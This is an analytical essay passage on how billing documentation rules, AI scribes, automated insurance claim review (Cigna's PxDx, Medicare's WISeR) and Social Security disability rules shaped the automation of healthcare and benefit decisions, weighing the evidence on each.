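In 1995 the AMA and the agency then in charge of Medicare published guidelines on how much documentation each level of visit needed. CPT Assistant's *About the Medicare Documentation Guidelines* (1995) says they wanted doctors and claim reviewers to apply the guidelines uniformly. Doctors didn't have to follow them, but CPT Assistant's *Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services Questions and Answers* (1995) warned that Medicare's reviewers would use them to verify that doctors had provided the services they billed for.

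The 1995 documentation guidelines gave only basic definitions of the levels of examination, which worried doctors. AAPC, a trade association for medical coders, says the 1997 revision was partly an attempt to create specific audit criteria. The *1997 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services* list the parts of an examination, such as inspecting the eardrum, as bullet points and set the level by how many the doctor performed and recorded.

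Medicare's reviewers could use whichever version of the exam guidelines favored the doctor, so they still had to deal with the vague one. One Medicare contractor, Highmark, made its own rule that a "detailed" examination needed four findings in each of four body areas or organ systems, according to The Hospitalist's *Determining Levels of Exam*. This rule came directly from people who needed a consistent way to check doctors' work.

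The baker's doctor could have written either of these notes under the 1997 rules. CMS uses the same ear symptoms in its own examples.

| | Shorter note | Longer note |
|---|---|---|
| Present illness | Dull ache, left ear, past 24 hours (3 elements) | Also swam two days ago; warm compress and ibuprofen helped (5 elements) |
| Body systems asked about | Ears | Ears, and general symptoms such as fever |
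| Past, family or social history | None | No earlier ear infections |
| Type of history | Expanded problem focused | Detailed |
| Examination findings | 6 | 12, across at least two body systems |
| Type of examination | Expanded problem focused | Detailed |
| **Level supported** | **3** | **4** |

For a returning patient, only two of the three components (history, examination and medical decision making) had to reach the billed level. The longer note therefore supports level 4 even if the doctor's decision was no harder than the one in the shorter note.

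CMS told doctors not to choose a billing level by the volume of documentation, and it required every service to be medically necessary. An auditor could have objected that a simple earache didn't call for twelve findings. But that would have required enough medical knowledge to decide how many findings the baker needed, whereas anyone could count them. As with the $2 audit of the loan file, checking the procedure was cheaper than checking the decision.

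In January 2021 CMS and the AMA stopped basing the billing level of office visits on a count of history and examination elements. Doctors now take whatever history and do whatever examination is medically appropriate, and choose the level by the complexity of their decision making or by time. The 1995 and 1997 guidelines ended altogether in January 2023, although auditors still need them for older notes, according to CodingIntel. Most hospitals that use AI scribes adopted them around or after that date, so counting elements can't be the direct reason for their spread, though it had shaped how doctors wrote notes for a quarter of a century.

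### The HITECH Act

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 helped move these notes from paper to computers. From 2011, Medicare and Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes, paid hospitals and doctors extra for "meaningful use" of certified electronic records. Medicare later cut its payments to those that didn't meet the conditions. One of the first conditions required a hospital to keep a current list of diagnoses as structured data for more than 80 percent of its patients.

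In *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2017), Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals eligible for the Act's payments with ineligible types, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterward. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly increase went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. If eligible hospitals would otherwise have sped up adoption only as much as ineligible ones did, the Act added about 8 points a year.

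This comparison between institutions inside and outside a program is better than any that credit scoring or floor trading offers. It shows that government policy sped up the move to electronic records, which coding software needs. But it doesn't measure automation, and it can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the conditions attached to it. Psychiatric hospitals might also have been slow to buy these systems for reasons unrelated to the program.

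### Templates, copied text and hired typists

Electronic records made it easy to produce a long note with little typing, because a template can fill in normal findings for the doctor to edit. The 1997 guidelines suited this, since a doctor who had recorded the relevant findings could cover the remaining body systems by stating that all others were negative. Doctors could also refer to an earlier history if they showed that they had reviewed it.

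Michael Wang, Raman Khanna and Nader Najafi (2017) traced the sources of text in hospital progress notes at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In a typical note, clinicians had typed 18 percent of the text and copied 46 percent from elsewhere, and the system had imported the other 36 percent.

Hospitals also hired people to help with documentation. Human scribes type the note while the doctor talks to the patient. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a program at two academic emergency departments where scribes reduced the time spent documenting by 36 percent. Other staff work on "clinical documentation integrity", which includes searching records for billable conditions that a doctor treated but never listed. Dashevsky (2026), in *How Ambient AI Scribes Are Changing Medical Coding Intensity*, calls this work labor-intensive and inconsistent. As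 in the banks' anti-money-laundering departments, documentation created jobs that later became an obvious target for software.

### The trials of AI scribes

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note for the doctor to correct and sign. Separate coding software reads the finished record and suggests codes to a human coder, while newer products assign the codes themselves. In AMA surveys cited by GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026.

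*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its competitor Nabla, or their usual methods. Compared with the control group, physicians with Nabla spent 9.5 percent less time writing notes, and those with DAX showed no significant change. eMarketer's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* puts the saving with Nabla at 23 seconds per note.

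These averages may understate how much time the tool saves when a doctor uses it. Physicians in the Nabla group used it for only 29.5 percent of visits. If all the savings came from those visits, and their notes would otherwise have taken the average time, Nabla cut the time per note by about a third. But doctors chose when to use it and may have picked the visits where it would help most.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial of the Abridge scribe at the University of Wisconsin. The researchers gave 66 clinicians access in three waves, in random order, so those still waiting served as a comparison group. With a few extreme readings removed, time spent on notes fell by 0.34 hours, or about 20 minutes, per eight-hour day. These clinicians used the scribe for a median of 71 percent of notes, much more than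 those at UCLA, which may explain some of the difference.

A larger study without random assignment found a similar effect. It compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with 6,772 who didn't, and adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight-hour day, according to Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*.

The trials provide less evidence about errors. The UCLA physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", averaging 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. Physicians can only report mistakes they notice, and Brady (2026) warns in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that many are hard to detect. In Wisconsin, researchers had a language model grade nearly 8,000 notes, and the average accuracy score was 4.44 out of 5. A model can check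 thousands of notes cheaply, but it may overlook the same kinds of mistakes as the model that wrote the notes.

### Whether the notes raise the bills

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 UCSF physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who didn't. It measured billing in relative value units, which Medicare uses to set payments. Adopters' billing rose by 1.81 units a week relative to the others', worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare rates, and insurers didn't deny more of their claims. Part of the increase came from 0.8 more visits a week. The physicians were volunteers, and the study couldn't establish whether the additional billing per visit reflected more care, more accurate coding or exaggeration.

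*AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026), citing work by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, reports that another health system gained $1,004 per provider each month. Over a year, that is about four times the UCSF figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the larger figure counts one system's revenue.

Trilliant Health looked at six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for returning patients and 12 to 20 points for new ones. Much of that period came before AI scribes were common, and it also included the 2021 rule change. There was no comparison group, so the figures can't show what the scribes contributed.

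Insurers have made the strongest accusations. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports that BCBSA estimated aggressive AI-enabled coding may account for about $2.3 billion in spending, and that a newer Blue Cross study put the added cost at $942 million through 2025. The insurers' main example is anemia after childbirth, where diagnoses tripled between 2022 and 2025 at the hospitals with the fastest growth while transfusions stayed about level. Doctors often treat milder anemia with iron, so the transfusion rate alone is weak evidence of overcoding. One insurer's audit, reported by Dashevsky, is more worrying because it found that fewer than 20 percent of the coded cases at a hospital system with unusually high numbers met the clinical criteria.

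Hospitals reject the accusation. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to other causes, including an aging population. An analyst at HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, argues that AI tools often find conditions already in the record that nobody had coded consistently. Both sides have money at stake, and both could be partly right, since an AI scribe can correct years of undercoding for one patient and add a doubtful diagnosis for another.

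### Scribes, transcriptionists and coders

Human scribes seem to be losing work first. At the University of Wisconsin, the number of clinicians using virtual scribes fell from 250 to 35 as the AI scribe spread beyond the trial, saving $4.4 million. These figures count clinicians rather than scribes, but demand for human scribes there almost certainly fell.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has for years projected a decline in jobs for medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' dictation. Speech recognition was already replacing them before AI scribes arrived. The bureau has also projected growth for medical records specialists, a group that includes coders, but it may not have accounted for software that codes without human help. GAO says such software could make human coders faster or replace them, and cites a developer whose product reportedly cut annual coding costs by more than $1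 million in the emergency departments of a five-hospital system.

The argument that oversight helped automation is stronger for medical coding than for AI scribes. Billing codes exist because insurers want every visit in standard categories, and years of coded records gave developers labeled examples, such as the Boston hospital codes used in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* A scribe works mainly from the conversation between doctor and patient, which no regulator required anyone to record. Doctors would also write notes without Medicare, to inform their colleagues and protect themselves legally. National Health Service doctors in England use AI scribes too, although their patients don't receive a bill for each visit.

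Billing affects what American doctors want from AI scribes. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* found that clinicians often valued these tools less for speed than for complete notes and wording that satisfies payment and compliance rules.

### From the paperwork to the diagnosis

Recording that the baker has an ear infection is a different task from deciding that she has one. The two tasks already overlap in coding. Some software searches the whole chart for conditions that a doctor mentioned but never listed as a diagnosis. Deciding whether a low blood count amounts to anemia is a medical judgment, even if the only immediate effect is on the bill. Dashevsky says most physicians never see the final codes, so a machine may in effect add a diagnosis that no doctor considered.

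Scribes also make doctors' thinking easier to record. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study of 17 family physicians, found that they began to address the patient and the scribe at the same time. A doctor who used to look into the baker's ear in silence might now say that the eardrum is red and bulging. Many such recordings, paired with the diagnoses and prescriptions, could help train a system to make the decisions itself. Doctors' corrections to the drafts could help too, much as the "codifier's curse" predicts.

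A likely next step is software that prepares orders as well as notes. *Shaping the Future of Men's Health* describes documentation agents that could place orders, with billing codes attached, for a physician to review. If physicians approve these orders as routinely as they approve notes, the software will in practice be making some treatment decisions.

There isn't yet good evidence that scribes have led to automated diagnosis. Some scribes don't keep their recordings. A note also records the doctor's conclusion without showing whether it was correct, and the patient may not come back if the treatment works, or may go to someone else if it fails. Developers can build diagnostic systems without scribes, using other medical data such as images and published cases. The law is a separate barrier, and Utah had to give special approval for its pilots of AI prescribing.

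### What an auditor learns from a machine's note

When doctors wrote every word, a detailed note was some evidence of a thorough visit, because inventing the details took effort and meant lying. Templates had already weakened that evidence. In a hypothetical case, doctors do a full examination in half of all earache visits. If they type the notes themselves, a complete set of findings might appear after 90 percent of full examinations and 20 percent of partial ones. An auditor who sees a complete set can then be about 82 percent confident that the doctor did a full examination. If a template raises those figures to 95 and 80 percent, the auditor's confidence drops to 54 percent, barely above the 50 percent it would be without the note.

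An AI scribe could reverse some of this loss, since it works from what people said during the visit. Its note may be more accurate than one a tired doctor typed from memory that night. In Wisconsin, AI-drafted notes also matched the final billing diagnoses better than notes by humans, scoring 6.87 out of 10 against 5.94. This score only measures how well the note and the bill agree, and they would agree even if both contained the same unjustified diagnosis.

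That danger grows if developers tune a scribe to the criteria that auditors use. Mahmoud and colleagues found that models trained on written criteria produced more complete but less factually correct output, and the same could happen with medical notes. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, propose random audits that compare the recording with the signed note. Trilliant Health also says recordings could settle many billing disputes. Recordings show how long a visit lasted, which matters when a doctor bills by time. GAO found that some tools don't store recordings or transcripts, which is a serious problem for auditors. Even a full recording can confirm only that the doctor said the baker's lungs were clear, not that the doctor listened to them carefully or was right.

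Insurers have also started automating claim review. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. This gives hospitals another reason to buy software that writes notes to fit the insurer's rules. The audit of anemia cases avoided this contest by testing the diagnosis against clinical criteria, using evidence the scribe didn't write, such as blood counts and treatment records. Such audits need people with medical training, so they cost more than checking the wording of a note.

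## Health insurance approvals: standard criteria, automated review and the physician's signature

Insurers use doctors' notes and billing codes to decide whether to pay for a treatment and how much. They make this decision either before the patient gets the treatment, in prior authorization, or after the bill arrives, in claim review. Either way, the main question is usually whether the treatment is medically necessary for this patient. Software can do a simple version of this check instantly by comparing codes with a list. Many states require a doctor to review any denial on medical grounds, so a doctor's signature is often the main safeguard against fully automated denials.

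Suppose the baker hurts her back lifting flour, and her doctor wants a scan. Her insurer's written criteria require six weeks of physical therapy first. She stopped after four because the exercises made the pain worse. A doctor reading her file might make an exception, but a program that only counts weeks of therapy would not.

Insurers can save money by refusing care, so regulators and accreditors want a way to check their decisions. Written criteria let an auditor see whether an insurer treats similar patients alike. Deadlines make it harder for insurers to refuse care by delaying a decision, specific reasons for a denial help patients appeal, and published denial rates let outsiders compare companies. The written criteria are also close to the instructions a programmer would need to automate the decisions.

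### The federal rule on electronic requests

In January 2024 CMS issued a rule on prior authorization, CMS-0057-F. It covers Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program, and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace (CMS 2024). It applies to services other than drugs, according to Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*.

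Most of the procedural requirements took effect in January 2026. When CMS released the rule, it said insurers would have until at least January 2027 to build the required application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one computer system request information from another. The APIs must use Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard that gives each kind of medical fact, such as a diagnosis or a procedure, a fixed format.

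CMS also recommends three technical guides for the prior authorization API, one for each step of a request. The doctor's system first checks with the insurer's system whether the baker's scan needs approval. It then retrieves the insurer's questions and fills in what it can from her medical record. Finally, it submits the request and receives the answer. A person at the insurer can still make the decision, but a program can also use the baker's history without anyone retyping it.

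| Requirement | How it helps overseers | How it helps automation |
|---|---|---|
| Decide urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days (marketplace plans are exempt) | Limits delays | Rewards faster processing |
| Give a specific reason for each denial | Helps patients and doctors challenge it | Labels past denials by cause |
| Publish approval and denial rates | Lets outsiders compare insurers | Very little |
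| Exchange requests through a standard API | Makes requests easier to trace | Supplies facts and criteria that a program can read |

The API requirement resembles the record-keeping mandate in the earlier loan example, because it makes insurers pay for standard data whether or not they automate. It may well speed up automation, but the deadline hasn't arrived, so it is too early to tell. Before the rule, some insurers had already been automating denials for more than a decade, using only the codes on the bill.

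### Cigna's PxDx system

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described Cigna's claim review system, PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna had hired to find savings, developed it with his team after 2010. For each test or procedure, they listed the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the diagnosis on a claim wasn't on the list, the software marked the claim for denial. Former employees said Cigna's doctors then signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

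Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, Cigna would have needed more than 70 doctors working full time for those two months. Muney told ProPublica that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors and would have been inefficient.

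The system changed which claims were worth denying. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim and a doctor reviewed it. Cigna had found it less expensive to just pay for cheap tests. In 2014 it added a test for nerve damage to the system's list, after estimating that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review would have cost.

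Many of these claims had gone unreviewed before PxDx, so it didn't replace a doctor's review of them. Like the alert software in banks, it reduced the work of checking enough that much more could be checked, but it left Cigna's doctors with almost nothing to do except sign.

One patient, himself a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a test is the usual way to discover one. An independent reviewer ruled for him seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

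Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving routine screenings that have the correct diagnosis codes. It pointed out that the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care. Cigna later added that most patients pay nothing extra even after a denial, and that PxDx is a simple sorting process that does not use AI or an algorithm.

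PxDx is poor evidence that oversight causes automation. It depended on standard billing codes, but Muney's stated motive was to save money, and no regulator had asked for the system. State laws on physician review may explain why a doctor had to sign the denials, but they didn't ensure that the doctor exercised any judgment. The evidence of how quickly the doctors worked came from records Cigna kept to manage its staff, including monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases each doctor had cleared, and it helped outsiders question whether the doctors were really reviewing claims.

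### The Cigna lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Their health plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement because they controlled PxDx. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading. He wrote that this wording doesn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (quoted in Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

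The decision is narrower than the quotation suggests. Drozd was ruling on Cigna's motion to dismiss, so he had to decide whether the patients had alleged enough to continue. He made no finding about how the doctors worked. He also relied on the wording of the plans, and another insurer could write its plans differently. He allowed some claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to proceed but dismissed a claim for the unpaid benefits.

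Drozd removed three of the six named plaintiffs because a Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx hadn't processed their claims, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. Even patients who sue evidently find it hard to tell how an insurer reached a denial.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate. It said its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial. It added that they could rely on Cigna's policies, which were already based on medical research, and would reverse a denial if an appeal showed that the service was necessary. This description doesn't mention the patient's full medical record, so the dispute is partly about whether a doctor who confirms that two codes don't match has made a medical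 judgment.

By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed giving the plaintiffs until October 29 to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and Cigna until January 11, 2027 to respond. An earlier order had set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

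### Algorithms in Medicare Advantage

Denials can do more harm when the patient is still receiving care. In November 2023, the estates of former patients sued UnitedHealth, which runs Medicare Advantage plans, for ending the patients' coverage for care after a hospital stay. They allege that the company breached its contracts by relying on AI, according to the Georgetown Litigation Tracker's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Payerchin (2023) reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. UnitedHealth denies that the AI tool makes coverage decisions.

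A US Senate investigation in 2024 raised similar concerns about several insurers. It found that Humana denied requests for care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation and nursing, at more than 16 times its overall denial rate, according to Kaizen Automation, an automation company. Insurers were introducing AI review tools at the time, but this care is expensive, and they may have scrutinized it more closely even before they used AI. To estimate the software's effect, investigators would need to compare denial rates for the same kind of care with and without the software.

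Appeals also give some evidence of how often denials are mistaken. In 2023, the chair of a House committee that was questioning Cigna about PxDx noted that members of its Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five prior authorization denials and won about 80 percent of those appeals, ProPublica reported. So about 16 percent of all those denials were overturned. The true share of mistaken denials could be higher, since most people never appealed, or lower, if some won by sending information the insurer hadn't seen. Because the figures cover denials of every kind, they can't show whether software made more mistakes than people did.

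### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 CMS began testing it for more services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, is due to run until the end of 2031. It applies to services that CMS considers vulnerable to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators.

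CMS hired one technology company for each state. The companies use AI to review requests and issue initial decisions, but a licensed clinician must approve any denial, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. In Texas, Cohere Health approved about 62 percent of requests at first and 84 percent after physicians had reviewed the rest, so physicians approved 22 of every 38 requests they reviewed. They were clearly doing more than signing off on the software's output. But the first stage may have sent them uncertain cases without recommending a denial, so we can't assume that all 22 approvals overruled the software.

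The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) adds that Medicare Advantage plans often approve more than 90 percent of requests. The Texas figures cover only one state over a short period. A lower approval rate isn't surprising, because WISeR targets services that CMS already suspects are overused.

The way WISeR pays its contractors could undermine the clinicians' independence. Each company receives a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, up to 20 percent according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The companies lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and CMS pays them less if they score poorly on quality measures (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*).

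The appeal penalty is weaker than it sounds, because an appeal is possible only if the provider performs the service anyway and submits a claim, according to DLA Piper (2026). Suppose a company gets 20 percent of the $600 that Medicare would have paid for an injection, or $120. If one in ten denials leads to a successful appeal, the company still earns an average of $108 per denial. If the patient goes without the injection, there is nothing to appeal, and the company keeps the $120 even if she needed the injection. The quality measures and CMS's audits therefore have to provide most of the deterrent against bad denials.

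Letters that EFF obtained through a lawsuit show that CMS intervened early. In February it told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company was supposed to make an initial decision within three. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. CMS also questioned Virtix Health in Washington about its pattern of denials and its blank or incomplete decision letters. The letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

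In a survey of 16 Washington state hospitals published by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democratic opponent of the model, hospitals reported that procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. Hospitals also reported adding staff to handle the paperwork. Even if AI saves labor at the contractors, some of the work may have moved to the hospitals.

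The best evidence so far about the effect on care comes from a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) reports that patients in the six states received 15 percent fewer steroid injections in the first half of 2026 than trends elsewhere would have predicted. Use of the other targeted services fell by nearly 20 percent. The gap was largest in the first three months and then narrowed. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports no significant change in services that WISeR didn't target, which makes it less likely that something else was reducing care in those states.

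Neprash said the study couldn't determine whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. It also can't isolate the effect of AI. Some doctors may have stopped asking for injections because they now needed permission, and might have done the same if people had handled every request. To measure the AI's effect, CMS would have to compare AI-based prior authorization with prior authorization by human reviewers under the same rules and payments.

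WISeR's future is uncertain. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the model, but Congress left the ban out of the stopgap spending law that expires on December 11, 2026.

The model is also hard to judge from outside. When Think Global Health asked the six contractors about it, two of them, Cohere Health and Humata Health (the Oklahoma contractor), referred questions about the data to CMS. CMS-0057-F requires private Medicare Advantage plans to publish their denial rates, but EFF had to sue to learn how Medicare's own experiment was working.

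### The case for automatic approval

Insurers have a good argument for letting software approve clear cases and having clinicians examine the rest. If the baker has completed her six weeks of therapy and meets the other criteria, she gains nothing by waiting for a doctor to confirm it. Software could approve the scan while she is still in her doctor's office. A mistaken approval costs the insurer money and may expose her to an unnecessary scan, but a mistaken denial could leave a serious condition undiagnosed. Some Medicare Advantage plans say that AI also helps their clinicians make decisions and reduces paperwork.

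This arrangement works only if clinicians really examine the requests the program doesn't approve. Otherwise the program effectively denies those requests, even though it can formally only approve. Because automatic approval takes little staff time, it also makes it practical to require authorization for more services, as Medicare has done with WISeR. Patients could then get faster answers but need permission more often.

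### What the law requires of the person who signs

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

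SB 1120 improves on a bare signature mainly by requiring the doctor to consider the patient's medical history. A doctor who saw only the codes for the baker's scan and diagnosis wouldn't comply, because the codes don't show why she stopped therapy. California had already allowed only licensed professionals to issue denials, and the patients suing Cigna rely on that older provision. But SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many cases an insurer can expect a doctor to clear in a day. An investigator would still have to establish that the doctor had considered the history, and a log showing that the doctor opened the file for a few seconds wouldn't settle that.

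Other rules specify less about what the reviewer must look at and focus more on attitude or expertise. Maryland requires insurance company doctors to be objective and flexible when they evaluate cases under certain employer plans. Its regulators told ProPublica that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to comply. WISeR requires a clinician with relevant expertise. It also limits the time for a decision, which protects patients from delay but can pressure reviewers to hurry.

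Doctors who review claims can be under intense pressure to hurry even without AI. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), former Cigna medical director Debby Day said her bosses cared more about speed than accuracy. Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on cases and warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. In the file of a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, she found and corrected a nurse's error that would almost certainly have led to a denial: the mother was listed as the patient. A doctor working to Cigna's targets could have missed the error and signed the denial with full legal authority.

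## Social Security disability claims: rules for consistency and software for judges

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays federal disability benefits. People it turns down can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for SSA but must decide each case free from agency pressure. SSA has spent nearly fifty years trying to make these judges' decisions more consistent, first with a table of rules and later with data and software.

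*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) puts the typical value of a successful claim at about $270,000 in lifetime benefits, plus Medicare coverage. Its account of SSA's reforms is detailed but comes partly from insiders. Kurt Glaze invented the agency's checking software, Insight, and coauthor Gerald Ray helped run the office that developed it.

### The five-step test

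SSA asks up to five questions about an adult's claim, in a fixed order:

1. Is the claimant still doing substantial paid work? If so, SSA denies the claim.
2. Does the claimant have a severe impairment that should last at least 12 months or end in death? If not, SSA denies the claim.
3. Is the impairment as serious as one of about 200 on an official list? If so, SSA awards benefits.
4. Can the claimant still do any of their past jobs? If so, SSA denies the claim.
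5. Can the claimant do any other work that exists in significant numbers in the national economy? If so, SSA denies the claim. If not, it awards benefits.

Before answering the questions about work, SSA must estimate the claimant's residual functional capacity, the most a person can still do despite the impairment. A state agency makes the first decision and reconsiders it on request. The claimant can then appeal to an administrative law judge, then to SSA's Appeals Council, and finally to a federal court.

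Two judges can follow all five steps and still disagree about how much weight a claimant can lift. In 1978 the law professor Jerry Mashaw and several colleagues found wide disparities between judges that apparently had subjective causes. Critics also said that vocational experts, who testified about which jobs a claimant could do, treated similar cases differently.

### The grid and a hotel maid's claim

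SSA issued its medical-vocational guidelines, known as the grid, in 1978. It added them to its regulations in February 1979 to make decisions more uniform, according to its policy ruling *SSR 83-10*. Congressional committees had been suggesting more specific criteria since 1960, and Glaze and colleagues say court decisions about expert testimony led SSA to develop the grid.

The grid applies at the fifth step. It gives a result for each combination of physical capacity, age, education and work experience that it covers. Calmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a back condition and high blood pressure, applied for benefits in 1979. The judge found that she could no longer work as a maid but could do "light work", which means lifting up to 20 pounds at a time and frequently lifting or carrying up to 10. She was 52, had a limited education and had done only unskilled jobs.

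The first row below shows Campbell's case under the current rules in SSA's *Appendix 2 to Subpart P of Part 404*. Each other row changes one fact.

| Capacity | Age | Education | Past work | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light work | 52 | Limited, but literate | Unskilled | 202.10 | Not disabled |
| Sedentary work only | 52 | Limited, but literate | Unskilled | 201.09 | Disabled |
| Light work | 55 | Limited, but literate | Unskilled | 202.01 | Disabled |
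| Light work | 52 | Illiterate | Unskilled | 202.09 | Disabled |

A federal appeals court ruled that SSA couldn't deny Campbell's claim without naming specific jobs she could do. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision and upheld the grid. It reasoned that SSA must use evidence from a hearing to decide what each claimant can do. But the question of which jobs exist in the national economy has the same answer for every claimant with the same abilities, so SSA could settle it once, by regulation, instead of hearing experts on it in every case.

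The Court also relied on the grid's limits. Claimants can offer evidence that a rule doesn't describe them, and a judge can't apply a rule that doesn't fit. For example, a judge can't deny a claim based on the grid alone if the person also has a mental illness or can't tolerate dust.

Justice William Brennan agreed that the grid was valid but criticized Campbell's hearing. One doctor had written that she could return to "light-duty work", and another that she could lift only 10 pounds. The judge dismissed the second report. Campbell said several times that she couldn't lift things, but the judge never asked her about it, or even how she did her shopping. Justice Thurgood Marshall added that she had no lawyer and that nobody had told her what "light work" meant. SSA later found her disabled from January 1981, after another judge took account of emotional problems that the first hearing hadn't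 explored.

A simple computer program could have applied the grid to Campbell, but it would have reached the same doubtful result, because any mistake was in the finding about lifting. The grid replaced some of the vocational experts' testimony, but the judge still had the harder job of deciding which row described the claimant. By contrast, the Dutch student-grant law that Bovens and Zouridis studied spelled out the whole assessment.

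The grid is still in use. In 2025 SSA planned an overhaul of its vocational rules but backed away after an outcry from advocates, according to the Empire Justice Center, a legal services group in New York.

### How the Appeals Council counted errors

The Appeals Council can remand a case (send it back to the judge) if the decision contains a legal error or lacks enough evidence. For years, its analysts described possible errors mostly in free text, on many different forms. One analyst might write that the judge "didn't really deal with" a doctor's opinion, and another might describe the same error differently, so it was hard to count how often the error happened.

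In the mid-2000s, members of the Council turned SSA's policies into a decision tree covering about 2,000 possible types of decision. SSA used the tree to build an electronic form, the Appeals Council Analysis Tool, which took analysts through a fixed series of questions and stored their answers as data, including the reason for each remand.

The Council's staff could now make heat maps, color-coded tables of how often each error occurred in different places. They found that nearly all errors were inadvertent. Judges and their staff had developed shortcuts that usually gave an acceptable result but sometimes skipped something the policy required. The Council used the data to plan training and to choose judges for "focused reviews", in which its staff examined a sample of a judge's decisions. It also made hundreds of changes to the procedural manual, many to clarify vague instructions.

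The office that did this work also set productivity targets and shortened training from 18 months to five. Its output rose from 94 cases per staff member in 2009 to 161 in 2017, and almost all of that increase came before it had Insight. It used some of the time saved to move about 6 percent of its staff into data analysis and similar projects. At first it did this quietly, because SSA had refused its requests for more people. No court or legislature had ordered it to build AI.

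### What Insight checks

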